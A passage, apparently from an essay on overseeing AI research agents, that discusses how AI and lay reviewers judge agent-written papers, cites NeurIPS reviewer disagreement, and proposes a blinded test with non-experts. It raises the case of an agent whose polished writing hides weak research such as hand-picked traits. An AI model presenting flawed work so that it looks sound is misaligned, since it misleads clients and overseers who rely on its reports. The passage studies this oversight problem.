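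The reviewer that always rejected the papers may not have been useful either. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

A non-expert would have had more trouble finding the faults that mattered most to the human reviewers. The AI reviews mentioned many of these faults, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions drawn from too few tests, but listed them among many minor complaints. A careful reader with no training in machine learning could probably see that the failure of six methods doesn't prove that every method will fail. The same reader would find it much harder to tell whether five hand-picked personality traits were a reasonable choice, or whether earlier researchers had already published the idea. Leike's principle helps with the problem of the six methods, because that problem can be explained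 in one sentence. For the others, the client would have to learn some of the field or trust the person who raised the objection.

An agent's research might therefore become more dangerous to a lay client if its writing improves before the research does. An agent that counted its pages, drew some good figures and wrote clearly would remove most of the faults a layperson could see, but the hand-picked traits would remain.

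Ordinary expert review might not catch them reliably either. The human researchers had written their papers for NeurIPS, a conference that sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The researchers who judged the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more about them than a typical reviewer would.

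Researchers could test laypeople directly by removing the names from the human and AI papers on personalities, matching their length and formatting, and asking people from other fields which one they would accept. If most chose the human paper, that would show they could tell a good paper from a bad one on this question. Finding out how often they would accept bad research would require repeating the test with many more papers, including some that AI agents wrote and experts judged to be good.
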